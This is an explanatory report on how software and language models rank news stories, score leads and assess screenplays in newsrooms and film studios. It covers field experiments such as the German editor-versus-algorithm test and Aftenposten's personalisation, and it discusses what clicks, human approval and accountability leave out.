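# AI in editorial and greenlighting decisions: evidence, human oversight and accountability in newsrooms and studios

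## How newsrooms and studios choose what to publish or make

Gatekeeping is deciding which of many possible stories or projects reach the public. In newsrooms, reporters and editors choose which events to cover, which drafts to run and where to place them. In film and television companies, script readers and executives choose which screenplays to buy, rewrite and finance. Both industries receive far more material than they can use, and both now use software to find leads, rank stories, read scripts and forecast revenue. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and some learned from past data to make predictions. A growing share uses large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can read, summarise, score and write it.

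White's founding study of gatekeeping, which predates these tools, looked at a wire editor, the person at a newspaper who picks from the stories that news agencies send. Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) recount in *Robo-Reporters* that White traced the editor's choices to personal preference and practical constraint, and that later researchers added newsroom routines, professional norms, economic pressure and wider social forces. Kraishan and colleagues would add the design of the software.

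### A news story, from lead to home page

A story begins as a lead, such as a tip, a press release or a line in a council document, and a reporter usually decides whether to look into it. At iTromsø, a Norwegian newspaper with a staff of 20, reporters spent two to three hours a day searching municipal archives. They often missed important stories, partly because they could see only document titles, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. The newspaper built a tool called Djinn, which collects over 12,000 PDF documents a month, summarises them and ranks them for reporters, according to Media City Bergen's *Case Study*. Journalists helped design the scoring used to rank the documents. In WAN-IFRA's *A small Norwegian newsroom punches above its weight* (2025), the newspaper reports that a two-hour search now takes five minutes and that Djinn helped produce six cover stories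 in one week. The newspaper's account does not include how many cover stories reporters found in an ordinary week before Djinn.

Djinn ranks by newsworthiness, an editor's judgement of how much a story deserves coverage or prominence. Journalists commonly cite surprise, scale, conflict and relevance to the audience, but they weigh these differently. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025), three members of the research team rated the same 75 potential leads. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So even a carefully designed newsworthiness score applies one version of a judgement on which colleagues differ.

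An editor then decides which stories to assign. At the magazine Science News, beat reporters talk to sources, read journal articles before their release and pitch the promising ones to the news editors. The main interviews start only after an editor agrees. At the Cincinnati television station WCPO, reporters, managers and producers argue over pitches in editorial meetings. Reporters may already have used an LLM to prepare a pitch. In a survey of 1,004 UK journalists in late 2024, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* found that 22% used AI for story research at least once a month.

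According to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Understanding the Press*, the reporter's first draft then goes to an editor, who asks for changes, and the second draft often goes to a copy editor or fact-checker. In the same UK survey, 30% of journalists used AI at least monthly for grammar checking or copy-editing, compared with 12% for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources.

Editors fairly low in the hierarchy approve routine stories. Science News, for example, leaves publication on its website to its digital editors. Riskier stories need approval from more senior staff. When other outlets had scoops that NPR, the US public radio network, had not matched, a memo published by KERA News (2019) required at least one of three named senior news executives to approve whether, when and what NPR reported.

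The last decision is where to place each story. *The New York Times* used to settle its front page in a daily "Page One" meeting of top editors and designers, which *NewsHomepages* (2025) cites as the print precursor of home page layout. Home page editors now do this work, and newsrooms have automated it more than any other step. In 2024 the Norwegian daily Aftenposten personalised 66 of the 80 positions on its home page for subscribers, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2024*. *The New York Times* uses algorithms to help fill nearly half of its home page, but editors can pin a story to the top, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024).

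### A screenplay, from submission to greenlight

A screenplay normally reaches a studio through an agent or producer, and an executive decides whether it deserves a reading. Books take a similar route. Sneider reports in *What's The Story?* that the studios keep scouts in New York who compile lists of new manuscripts, and that executives read the loglines, descriptions of a few lines at most, to choose which manuscripts to send on.

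Scripts selected for review go to a story analyst, or script reader, who writes coverage, a report with a summary, comments and a verdict such as pass, consider or recommend. An analyst typically reads and covers one script a day. The verdict is only advice. Sneider notes that some scripts analysts strongly recommend never get made, and others are made elsewhere. A pass has more influence than a recommendation, because it gives a busy executive a reason not to read the script. LLM tools such as Callaia now produce coverage in much the same form.

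If the studio likes the material, it goes into development. Executives give notes, the writer revises, and producers try to attach a director and actors. One analyst at Universal told Sneider that executives will send even an established producer away until the "package" of script and talent is complete, so their judgement at this stage depends only partly on the writing. Producers can also use forecasting software during development. *AI at the greenlight* (Zalipour, 2026) describes how a producer of *Come Together*, a German–New Zealand drama, uploaded the draft script to a Swiss service called Largo.ai. Its reports included comparable films, suggested actors with "match scores", and projected revenue.

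The greenlight is the decision to commit money to making a film or series. At a large studio, the head or a small group of senior executives usually makes this decision, while an independent film needs the agreement of several financiers. Cinelytic, a forecasting platform, lets executives change the lead actor or genre and see how projected revenue changes. Warner Bros announced a deal in 2020 to use it to help with budgets and release plans. According to Zalipour, the deal was not meant to automate creative decisions.

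### What the tools do, and with what authority

The tools in both industries perform five functions.

| Function | In a newsroom | In a studio or streaming company |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Puts council documents or home page stories in order | Puts titles in order on a streaming service's home screen |
| Score | Gives a lead a newsworthiness rating | Rates how well an actor fits a role |
| Forecast | Estimates how likely a reader is to click | Projects box-office revenue |
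| Summarise | Condenses a long document for a reporter | Writes the synopsis in coverage |
| Check | Flags a grammatical slip or a doubtful fact | Compares a script's length and pacing with industry norms |

One product often combines several of these. Djinn summarises, scores and ranks.

How much a tool matters depends more on its authority than on its function. Some tools only advise, so a person sees the full case alongside the software's assessment. The makers of *Come Together*, who knew their script thoroughly, read Largo.ai's reports with some curiosity but changed nothing. Other tools filter which cases a person sees. Some act unless a person overrides them. For example, a personalised home page places stories for each subscriber without an editor approving each placement.

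The same software can move from one level of authority to another as workload grows, without any change to its code. Machine-written script coverage is advice if an executive reads every script along with it, but it becomes a filter if the executive has forty scripts for the weekend and opens only those marked "recommend". An iTromsø reporter can open the document that Djinn ranked 9,000th, but with 12,000 arriving each month, it is hard to imagine anyone doing so.

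### Why a filter can settle a case

Newsrooms and studios often reassure people with a rule that a person approves everything. Under this rule, an editor can reject bad items that a filter lets through, but cannot rescue good items that the filter removes. If a tool passes on 70% of the leads an editor would have wanted, the newsroom can publish at most 70% of them from that source, however careful the editor is, even though a person approves every story.

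A field test by Hagar and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many good leads an AI filter could miss. Over a week, a pipeline built on OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, drew 274 potential leads from 89 articles about AI in journalism and scored each from 1 to 5. A reporter on that beat, who was also one of the paper's authors, then rated a random sample of 20. With a cutoff score of 4, recall was 0.50, meaning that only half of the leads the reporter rated highly made the cutoff. The reporter read the other half as part of the test, but staff in a newsroom that showed them only high-scoring leads would not have seen them. The estimate is very rough because it rests on 20 leads and one rater, and newer models may do better. The direction of the errors is perhaps more telling. When the model scored a lead too low, it tended to undervalue practical impact relative to technical novelty,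 so a newsroom relying on its scores could miss stories that matter mainly for their practical impact.

Sources can also pass through several filters. In that test, Google keyword alerts had already selected the articles before the model read any of them. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, add more filters within a single assignment. Kraishan and colleagues ran four agent designs through 50 journalism tasks each, and the one design whose filtering they could follow stage by stage rejected 71.7% of its sources. Rejecting most sources is not a fault in itself, since human reporters do the same, but an editor who approves the finished text sees only the sources the agent kept. In the designs built on ready-made frameworks, the software's inner layers hid much of the filtering even from the researchers. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation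 of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, make the same complaint about tools that alert reporters to possible news. These tools change who or what does the gatekeeping, and it is often unclear how they do it.

Software filters are not necessarily worse than what they replace. Nobody at iTromsø was reading 12,000 documents a month before Djinn, and reporters who skim titles and executives who skim loglines are also filtering. Djinn works from the documents themselves and may well miss fewer stories. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the documents it ranked low, because approving its output doesn't show what it missed.

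### Two words with several meanings

Whether a tool improves decisions depends on what "quality" means, and people in these industries use the word for at least three things. One is accuracy and public value, or whether a story is true and tells people something they need to know. Another is audience response, which companies measure in clicks, subscriptions or ticket sales. The third is artistic merit, which covers the originality and craft of a script or film.

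Different measures of quality can conflict. Bastian and colleagues point out that whoever designs a news-ranking tool must choose what to optimise for, and that clicks are an easy target while an informed citizen is hard even to define. Even a simple "most read" list reflects such a choice, because it treats the most popular stories as the ones that matter most to society. In film, the conflict is between revenue and art. Largo.ai compared the script of *Come Together* with past films and reported that its first act was longer than average, but the writers had intended the slow opening. They also counted it as a success to put a professional Muslim woman at the centre of a New Zealand story, which a revenue forecast would not measure. Zalipour co-wrote the script and so is a party to the disagreement, but the disagreement is real whichever side had the better film in mind. Evidence that a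 tool raises clicks or forecasts revenue accurately therefore does not show that it leaves readers better informed or identifies better scripts.

"Accountability" can mean being able to explain a decision or bearing its consequences. Studios already divide these between different people. The story analyst explains in the coverage comments why a script does or does not work, and the executive who approved the film answers for the loss if it fails. Kraishan and colleagues make a related distinction between answering for past decisions and taking responsibility for future ones.

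Software can make a decision easier or harder to explain, depending on the type of tool. As Bastian and colleagues note, a newsroom can write out the formula that a ranking system uses, but an LLM remains a black box even when the newsroom adjusts its instructions. The consequences of a decision, however, always stay with a person or company, because a program cannot lose its job or pay damages. That person or company may be unable to explain the decision.

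### Many small choices and a few large ones

Newsrooms and studios differ mainly in the scale and timing of their decisions. A newsroom makes hundreds of small choices a day and can revise most of them by moving a story down the page, rewriting a headline or publishing a correction. Some mistakes, especially false accusations, are hard to correct, but an editor can compare two versions of a home page and see how readers respond within hours. A studio makes a few very large bets and learns the results of each one years later, by which time the executive who made it may have left.

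Newsrooms can test selection tools more directly than studios can. A newsroom can use a ranking system for half its readers and an editor's selection for the other half. Studios can't run a similar comparison because they cannot make the same film twice, and a rejected script usually leaves no result at all. Zalipour reports that ScriptBook, a script-analysis company, trained its software on more than 6,500 screenplays with known box-office outcomes. All of these had already been chosen for production, so the software could not learn from the outcomes of scripts that script readers and executives turned down, which are most of the scripts such a tool would be used to assess.

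## Ranking stories on news sites: field experiments and live systems

Home pages provide the best evidence of what happens when software takes over part of an editor's job. *The New York Times* has described its ranking system in some detail. Three economists have run a very large experiment at a German news site that directly compared an algorithm with editors. Most of the other evidence comes from publishers testing their own products.

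### How The New York Times ranks stories

The Times publishes over 250 stories a day, and its home page has room for 50 to 60 at a time. Editors used to choose and place all of them by hand. Software now helps fill some of the page's modules, the blocks that each hold a few stories. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the newspaper, describes the process in Nieman Lab as three steps: pooling, ranking and finishing.

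Pooling produces a list of stories eligible for a module. Editors pick the stories one by one or set rules for an automatic search. Until 2018, The New York Times's "Recommended For You" module could draw on almost anything from the previous week, according to Coenen's 2019 talk, *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*. Editors have chosen the pools since 2018.

Ranking puts the pool of stories in order, often with a bandit algorithm. The algorithm divides exposure between stories that have done well and stories with little data, and adjusts the ranking based on readers' responses, usually clicks. A story's click-through rate is its clicks divided by its impressions, the number of times it appeared on a reader's screen.

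For each story, the system stores an estimate of the click-through rate and a range of values that would fit the data so far. When a reader opens the page, the software draws a number at random from each story's range and puts the story with the highest number first. A story with a lot of data has a narrow range, so its number barely changes from one reader to the next. A new story has a wide range and sometimes gets a high number, so some readers see it and the system collects data on it. In 2019 the Times updated the estimates every 15 minutes, and its data scientists could adjust how often the system showed stories with little data.

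A "contextual" bandit also uses information about the reader, such as their location or the sections they usually read. Coenen's team reported that its early bandits had higher click-through rates than either editors' choices or a random order. The bandits also showed older stories more often than editors did, and some of those stories were still attracting readers.

The Times combines the bandit's estimates with a measure of editorial importance. Editors can provide this measure by ranking the stories in the pool, or the software can infer it from how long a story stayed in a prominent place on the home page.

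Finishing applies rules that can change the order. A pinned story stays at the top for every reader until an editor unpins it. A "boosted" story also starts at the top, but moves down at a speed that editors set. Other rules push down stories that a reader has already opened or repeatedly passed over. In one module, "In Case You Missed It", a story disappears for 30 days after someone reads it, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*.

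Some of these rules exist because editors objected to earlier versions. They worried that less popular stories would get too little exposure, so the data scientists added a guaranteed minimum number of impressions. A high minimum reduces engagement, so the two teams use A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen groups, to decide where to set it. Reporters couldn't find their own stories on the home page because the filter had hidden the ones they had already read, so engineers built a browser extension that shows staff everything in the pool.

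In spring 2024, the Times made algorithmic ranking permanent in its features module, near the top of the page. Yang reports that editors then made a third fewer daily updates to the module and that engagement rose.

### A worked example

Suppose a module has one free slot and two candidate stories, a feature about sleep and a new investigation into water safety. Each story's score is its click-through rate, plus an allowance for uncertainty, plus 0.2 percentage points for each point of an editor's importance rating. All figures in this example are invented, and the formula is simpler than a real one.

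| | Sleep feature | Water investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 10,000 | 200 |
| Clicks | 600 | 8 |
| Click-through rate | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Editor's rating, out of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Points added for importance | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Score | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The sleep feature ranks well ahead of the investigation on clicks alone. But the investigation's 4% click-through rate is based on only eight clicks, so its true rate could well be higher. The allowance for this uncertainty is one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the click-through rate and *n* the number of impressions. Adding it narrows the gap to 6.2% for the sleep feature and 5.4% for the investigation, and the editor's rating then puts the investigation ahead.

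The order depends on the weight given to that rating. At 0.1 points instead of 0.2, the sleep feature ranks higher, with 6.4 points to 6.3. The weight sets how many clicks the newspaper will give up for an important story, which is an editorial decision even if a data scientist enters it.

If the investigation's click-through rate is still 4% after 2,000 impressions, its allowance shrinks to 0.4, its score falls to 6.2, and it drops behind the sleep feature. Even a rating of 10 would not put it back in front, but an editor could still pin it.

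The Times's bandit uses random draws instead of a fixed allowance, with a similar effect. Ignoring the editor's rating, the investigation would at first get the slot on about one visit in ten. After 2,000 impressions with a 4% click-through rate, it would almost never get it.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights Aftenposten uses to rank stories. The system combines four scores, each from 0 to 100. Recent clicks count for 40% of the total, while recency, recent click-through rate on the front page and predicted personal interest count for 20% each. Journalists give every story a news value when they publish it, but this value affects the ranking only through the recency score. Recency counted for 25% before Aftenposten added the personal score, so personalisation slightly reduced the weight of the journalists'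 judgement. Editors still choose the pool of stories and place the first four by hand.

### Editors against an algorithm in Germany

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) tested whether an algorithm could choose a home page story better than editors on a German news site. The site had over 20 million visitors a month, earned most of its revenue from advertising and had no paywall. Their working paper (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) gives a fuller account.

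From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to one of two home pages. On one, editors ordered all of the roughly 80 articles. On the other, editors chose the first three stories, and an algorithm chose the fourth from those the editors had placed lower on the page, typically moving it up about ten places. The experiment covered 154.6 million visits, and regular readers sometimes saw one version and sometimes the other.

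The algorithm was adapted from a method that Google engineers developed for Google News. It starts with what all readers are clicking on now and adjusts this for the individual, relying more on personal history as that history grows. Suppose, with invented figures again, that sport is getting 10% of all clicks and that one reader has clicked on sport at three times the average rate. If the designers give the general trend the weight of ten clicks, the algorithm predicts that sport will get 20% of this reader's clicks after ten recorded clicks and 28% after 90. For a reader with no history, the prediction is 10%.

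In a direct comparison of the two pages, the fourth slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it than when editors did. When the researchers instead compared each person's visits across the two versions, the algorithm got about 4% more clicks. The second method leaves out anyone who visited only once. The algorithm had no history for those people, which probably explains most of the difference. A site that used this algorithm to fill the slot for every visitor should expect something closer to the first result.

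Editors did better than the algorithm with readers who had made up to three earlier visits. The algorithm moved ahead at about five visits, and by 50 visits its choices were getting 18.5% more clicks than the editors' choices. Data from further visits added little. The crossover point is uncertain, because a 2019 draft put it at about ten visits, according to Aeppel's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*.

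This pattern suggests that the algorithm did better than the editors because it fitted stories to individuals, not because it had better news judgement. The editors had to choose one story for everybody. When the algorithm could use only general trends, it did as well as the editors for readers with mainstream tastes and worse for readers with unusual ones. The researchers also tested whether people simply like the idea of a personal recommendation. In an online test with 1,413 participants, labelling a randomly chosen story "Recommended for you" made no difference to clicks.

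Data about individual readers lost its value quickly. For the first six days of January 2018, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about them. Its choices got 11% fewer clicks than the editors' choices during that time, and the deficit grew each day. Readers with long histories were less affected.

The researchers expected editors to do better when the news was surprising, and the evidence partly supports this. The algorithm fell behind the editors on clicks to sports stories when German athletes won Olympic gold medals. It also fell behind on the 20% of days when demand for at least one kind of news was unusually high. But it stayed ahead on clicks to political stories on two surprising days in politics, though its lead shrank by about 12% during coalition talks and by about 62% when searches for "resignation" spiked.

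Kizielewicz (2023), writing for Carnegie Mellon University in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, reports that more experienced editors did better than less experienced ones. Peukert and colleagues estimate that the best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. An obvious combination would use editors' choices for new readers and on days of big news, and the algorithm for regular readers at other times.

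The case for full automation is weaker. The working paper estimates that automating the whole home page would bring in about $18,270 a month in extra advertising revenue, while a data scientist would cost roughly $7,200. That calculation applies the gain of nearly 4% among returning readers to all of the site's clicks, and assumes that the result from one slot would hold for the rest of the page. If it used the result from the plain comparison instead, it would show a fall in revenue.

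Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) registered the study reported in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* a year after it ended, with clicks as the only primary outcome. The late registration is a minor concern for the main results, given the number of visits, but a more serious one for the comparisons between types of reader and types of day, which the researchers could have picked after seeing the data. The study also tested one fairly simple algorithm, now more than eight years old, at one site.

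### What clicks leave out

Readers click before they read a story, so a click shows only that the headline, picture and position on the page attracted them. An editor who gives the fourth slot to a dull but necessary report on pension law may have made the right choice, even though that choice will lose a comparison based on clicks.

Claussen and colleagues reply that editors at an advertising-funded site want clicks too, noting that the subjects with the most slots on the home page also get the most clicks. This evidence is partly circular, because a slot on the home page brings clicks. Their point that the site's editors watched the traffic figures closely is stronger support.

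Other measures of reader behaviour can reveal some of the problems with relying on clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a study of Japan's most popular news app, in which low-quality articles often had high click-through rates but readers tended not to finish them. When the app limited its recommendations to articles rated high quality, click-through rates and advertisers' sales went up. So a publisher that optimises for clicks alone may not maximise its income.

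Click-through rates can also rise without people reading much more. For 34 days from November 2023, Aftenposten compared its personalised ranking with its older, non-personalised one among about 58,000 subscribers using mobile devices. Personalisation raised the click-through rate by 14.6%, mostly because impressions per reader fell by 11.7%. Clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%. Holzleitner and colleagues, three of whom work for the newspaper's owner, Schibsted, interpret this as readers finding what they wanted with less scrolling. That is plausible, and less scrolling is convenient, but those readers also saw fewer headlines, and people learn some of the news from headlines they never click on.

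In a 2010 test at Google News, which Holzleitner and colleagues also review, a better algorithm raised click-through rates on recommended stories by 30%. The rate for the home page as a whole did not increase, because the recommendations drew clicks away from other stories. But people visited the site 14% more often, so they may have liked the change in a way that the click-through rate did not measure.

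### Two publishers' own accounts

*The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, launched a ranking system called Sophi in 2015. It automates most decisions about where stories appear on the home page and main section pages, and also runs the paywall. By 2020 it operated across 99% of the newspaper's digital properties, according to Hermida and Simon's *AI in the Newsroom*. The newspaper later made Sophi a separate company, which the analytics firm Mather Economics bought in 2023.

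Sophi differs from the Times's bandit mainly in its goal. It scores stories by their commercial value, including how much they help to attract and keep paying readers. The editor-in-chief, David Walmsley, has said that journalists can override it without having to give a reason. Editors did so when readers wanted more coverage of Donald Trump than the newspaper could produce and Sophi's recommendations reflected that demand. They chose to publish less because Trump stories were crowding out other subjects, and they thought the balance was bad for readers.

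Sophi had measured demand correctly in this case, but the editors wanted something other than demand. They could also see the problem easily because the page was full of Trump stories. An override is much less likely to help a story that has slipped down the page, because editors may not notice it.

The newspaper's director of business development credited Sophi with a 222% increase in registrations and a 51% increase in subscription conversions. These are the company's own figures, from when it was selling the software to other publishers. Without a comparison group, Sophi's effect cannot be separated from that of other changes at the newspaper. Hermida and Simon note that trade press coverage was overwhelmingly positive and included little about risks.

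Amedia, which owns local newspapers in Norway, reports similar results in its presentation *Trusting the machine*. By its own figures, sorting part of a front page automatically raised click-through rates by 12%, and automating the entire front page raised them by 18%. Gains were larger in single modules, where lists of popular stories the reader had missed, selected using the reader's age, sex and location, got 71% more clicks per impression than items editors had chosen by hand. The presentation gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these tests, and a large gain in one module may include clicks that would otherwise have gone to neighbouring modules.

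Amedia found that simple rules worked better than using AI to predict which stories would interest which readers. The company also admits that it underestimated how much its front-page editors needed to know before they would give up control. It built dashboards and browser tools for them, and when the newspaper Tønsbergs Blad first tried a fully automated front page, the product team stayed in contact with the newsroom minute by minute. Editors' complaints led to quick corrections of what Amedia calls "stranger side effects". The same automation would probably have gone worse in a newsroom where nobody was watching it.

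Both publishers say automation frees journalists for other work. At Amedia's *Avisa Nordland*, revenue fell by 33% between 2012 and 2024, and the newsroom shrank accordingly. Without an algorithm, a newspaper in that position may realistically have only an overstretched editor updating the front page twice a day, a lower standard than the German editors set.

### Stories that never get a chance

A ranking system learns only from the stories it shows. If a story starts near the bottom of the page, few people see it, so few click on it. A system that counts clicks then keeps it there, because it treats a story that few people saw the same way as one that many people saw and skipped.

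Suppose two stories are equally appealing, and readers click on each one 5% of the times they see it. If the site shows the first story 10,000 times and the second 1,000 times, the first gets 500 clicks and the second gets 50. A "most read" list then puts the first story far ahead, which gives it still more exposure. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's earlier choices about what to show affect the click data it uses for later ones.

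Using click-through rates instead of click totals solves part of the problem, because both stories then score 5%, but position also affects the rate. In *Nudges for news recommenders*, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-day experiment with a news app in the UK and found that more prominent placement made people more likely to select environmental stories, engage with them and remember them. A high click-through rate at the top of a page is therefore partly due to the story's position.

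Bandits weaken the loop by giving unfamiliar stories some exposure, and the Times's guaranteed minimum does the same more crudely. It is harder to decide how long the trial should last. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a bandit that tests alternative headlines while limiting the losses from the trial. The system permanently discards a headline once there is enough evidence that it is worse than its rivals. This makes sense for headlines because the story stays up under a different one. Discarding whole stories this way would be riskier because readers may become interested later. For example, a report on a little-known virus may get no readers in January but be the most important story on the site in March.

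Some parts of a ranking system can recreate the feedback loop that other parts were meant to break. Aftenposten's personal score uses only articles with at least 100 clicks in the previous 21 days, so a story needs clicks from elsewhere before the software can match it to the readers most likely to want it. At the Times, one measure of editorial importance is how long a story has already spent in a prominent position, so an editor who leaves a story at the top over a quiet weekend may unintentionally raise its measured importance.

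The loop can also affect which stories get written. Walmsley reviews Sophi's scores each year and has said that the lowest-scoring stories get so little engagement that they are probably not worth doing. That may often be right, especially for routine copy that readers can find elsewhere. But the scores cannot distinguish stories that readers rejected from stories that few readers saw. Before dropping a subject, a newsroom could test this by giving a random sample of its low-scoring stories a few hours in a good position.

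### Does ranking narrow what people read?

In the German experiment, the algorithm somewhat narrowed the range of subjects people read about. Claussen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, which squares each subject's share of a person's clicks and adds up the results. Someone who reads only politics scores 1, and someone who divides their clicks equally among four subjects scores 0.25. Readers' scores were about 6% higher when the algorithm chose the story. The effect grew as people made more visits, and it was stronger among those whose reading was already narrow.

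The researchers' claim to have causal evidence that algorithms lead readers down a "rabbit hole" seems too strong. The index covered clicks on the fourth slot, which received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so people's overall reading may hardly have changed. But the algorithm controlled just one slot, and the experiment can't show what would happen if it controlled most of the page.

In Aftenposten's test, personalisation appeared to widen the range of articles that readers saw and clicked on. The number of different articles seen on an average day rose from 142 to 245, and the number with at least one click rose from 128 to 229. Clicks were also spread slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections, and popular articles received a smaller share of them.

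Both results can be true. The German study measured variety for each reader, while the Norwegian study counted articles and sections across the whole group. If one subscriber reads only sport and another only culture, the group's reading looks balanced even though each person's has narrowed. The German algorithm also replaced an editor's choice, whereas Aftenposten added personalisation to software that had given half its weight to popularity, so almost any change there would have spread attention more widely. Holzleitner and colleagues expect a better-informed readership in the long term, but they did not measure what readers knew.

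Publishers also worry about losing a shared set of top stories. The New York Times promises "a shared news judgment for the most important news of the day" in its reader help page *Personalization* (2023). To keep that shared set, publishers usually let editors choose the top of the page and personalise what comes below, but this does not suit every format. POPROX, a platform that sends personalised newsletters of Associated Press stories, uses a single ranked list for each reader. Its researchers explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) that they can't rely fully on the agency's editorial choices to identify the top news, and would need an algorithm for that as well.

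Designers can also make variety one of the system's goals. In a ten-day test with about 1,100 readers at a Dutch financial newspaper, the recommender gave more weight to recent stories. Holzleitner and colleagues report that the recommendations became more diverse without becoming noticeably less accurate. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) tests a way to vary the frame, or angle, of the stories recommended to each person. At the strongest setting, readers in a dataset from the US broadcaster NPR would have received an average of 1.8 frames new to them. In a second dataset, EB-NeRD, the average was only 0.2, largely because those readers had already seen about three times as many frames. The researchers used records of past reading, so the test shows what the software would have recommended, not what people would have read.

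Readers do not seem to resent this kind of steering, at least in small amounts. In *Nudges for news recommenders*, moving environmental stories up the page did not lower satisfaction with the app. For another experiment, during state elections in Lower Saxony, Germany, researchers built a smartphone app that recommended political news and varied the parties it covered. *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* reports that such a system can increase people's knowledge of minority parties, and that it did not change how they voted.

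## Tests of language models on news judgement

Home page ranking systems learn mostly from clicks. A newsroom can instead try giving an LLM a written description of what its editors think makes a story worth covering. To check whether this works, researchers usually have the model and some editors score the same stories and measure how closely the scores agree.

### Writing down what counts as news

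*The Philadelphia Inquirer* tested Scrape, a tool that finds items for its local newsletters, against an editor's own searches. The editor had been spending about 12 hours a week checking sources such as municipal meetings, school calendars and Facebook pages. According to the Lenfest Institute's *How The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scrape* (2026), the team ran the model every day on the editor's list of sources and compared its tips with the ones the editor had found by hand. Every other day the editor marked which tips were useful, and the team used those marks to revise the model's instructions. Early versions produced many tips about rescheduled meetings and routine road closures, and the team spent three or four months making corrections before most of them were gone.

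The team also described each newsletter's readers to the model. Readers in Chester County, for example, wanted news about local government and state decisions that affected them, as well as restaurants and shops. A restaurant opening can therefore be news in one newsletter but not in another.

Chua (2026) reports in *Judgment Call* that AlaskaNews, a site run mostly by AI agents, publishes most of its stories automatically and gives its main agent a more general list of "news signals" to look for, such as decisions, deadlines, votes and spending. These signals suit news that institutions announce, but an agent using them is less likely to pick up a story that starts with a tenant's complaint.

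Writing the criteria down at least makes them a deliberate choice. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) warn that newsrooms tend to hand judgement over to LLMs through everyday use, without adopting a policy to do so.

### Finding leads and scoring them

Hagar and colleagues wrote their prompt for a reporter who covers generative AI in newsrooms. They instructed the model to consider whether a lead is true, new, interesting and important, and then to score it from 1 to 5. A lead deserves a high score if it is relevant to current social issues, could affect many people, could cause controversy and would make sense to a general audience, with the last criterion counting double.

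The researchers refined the prompt using 63 trade articles. For the test, three of them took 20 of those articles, listed 75 uses of AI that could be leads, and scored each one. The results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the expert labels came from researchers who had developed the prompt, and the test reused articles they had refined it on.

They first tested whether models could find the leads. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of the 75 and listed seven others that the researchers had not. Its precision, the share of its leads that were on the researchers' list, was 72/79, or 0.91. Its recall, the share of the researchers' leads that it found, was 72/75, or 0.96. The F1 score combines the two:

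F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.94

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a good score by listing everything. The result shows that o3 could find mentions of newsroom AI in an article, but it is weak evidence of news judgement because the scoring counted a dull lead as much as an exciting one.

The researchers then compared each model's newsworthiness scores with the average of their own.

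| Model, oldest first | F1 for finding leads | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 16% | 72% |
| o3 | 0.94 | 44% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 37% | 80% |

The 92% for o4-mini comes from a lenient test, since a score only had to be within one point of the editor's on a five-point scale. A score of 3 passes unless the editor gave a 1 or a 5. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, compared with 3% on a scale of 1 to 100.

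A model can also pass this test perfectly and still choose the wrong stories. Here are some invented scores:

| Lead | Editor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward to close | 4 | 3 |
| School budget cut | 4 | 3 |
| Café opens in park | 3 | 4 |
| Mayor gives speech | 3 | 4 |
| Road resurfacing | 2 | 3 |

Every score is within one point of the editor's. But if the newsroom sends the reporter only leads that score 4 or more, the reporter sees the leads about the café and the speech and misses those about the hospital and the school budget.

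The real scores have a similar problem, because the errors that Hagar and colleagues report imply that the average human scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points. If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, a program that gave every lead the overall average score, without reading any of them, would have been within one point about 86% of the time, the same as o3.

The models did better than that program in one respect, because their scores contained some information about which leads were stronger. Their correlation with the average human score ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The models tended to score all leads too high, which a newsroom could correct. A perfect match was not possible because the three researchers agreed so little with each other.

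### What the beat reporter knew

Agreement was much lower in the week-long field test. The reporter and o3 gave similar scores on average, 3.47 and 3.27, but their scores for individual leads were within one point only 47% of the time. That is slightly worse than random scoring, though the percentage seems to come from just 15 leads, so chance could explain much of the result.

The disagreements are more informative than the percentage. The model gave high scores to vague leads such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which might have become interesting after more reporting. The reporter wanted concrete cases, technical details, the scale and timing of a project, how it would pay for itself, and someone to call. None of the four news values in the prompt covers how specific a lead is, so a better prompt might resolve some of the disagreements.

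Novelty is harder to put in a prompt because it depends on what the reporter already knows. The model read each article separately, and four of the 20 leads in the sample were duplicates. Only three leads were new to the reporter and rated highly by both the reporter and the model. At about 15 cents a run, three good leads may still be worth having if the reporter also keeps reading other sources.

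### Scoring stories for public service values

Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tested a different set of values for the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Its members share about 2,000 new stories a day through a project called A European Perspective, and editors choose some of them for a wider audience. The project's selection criteria are in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach.

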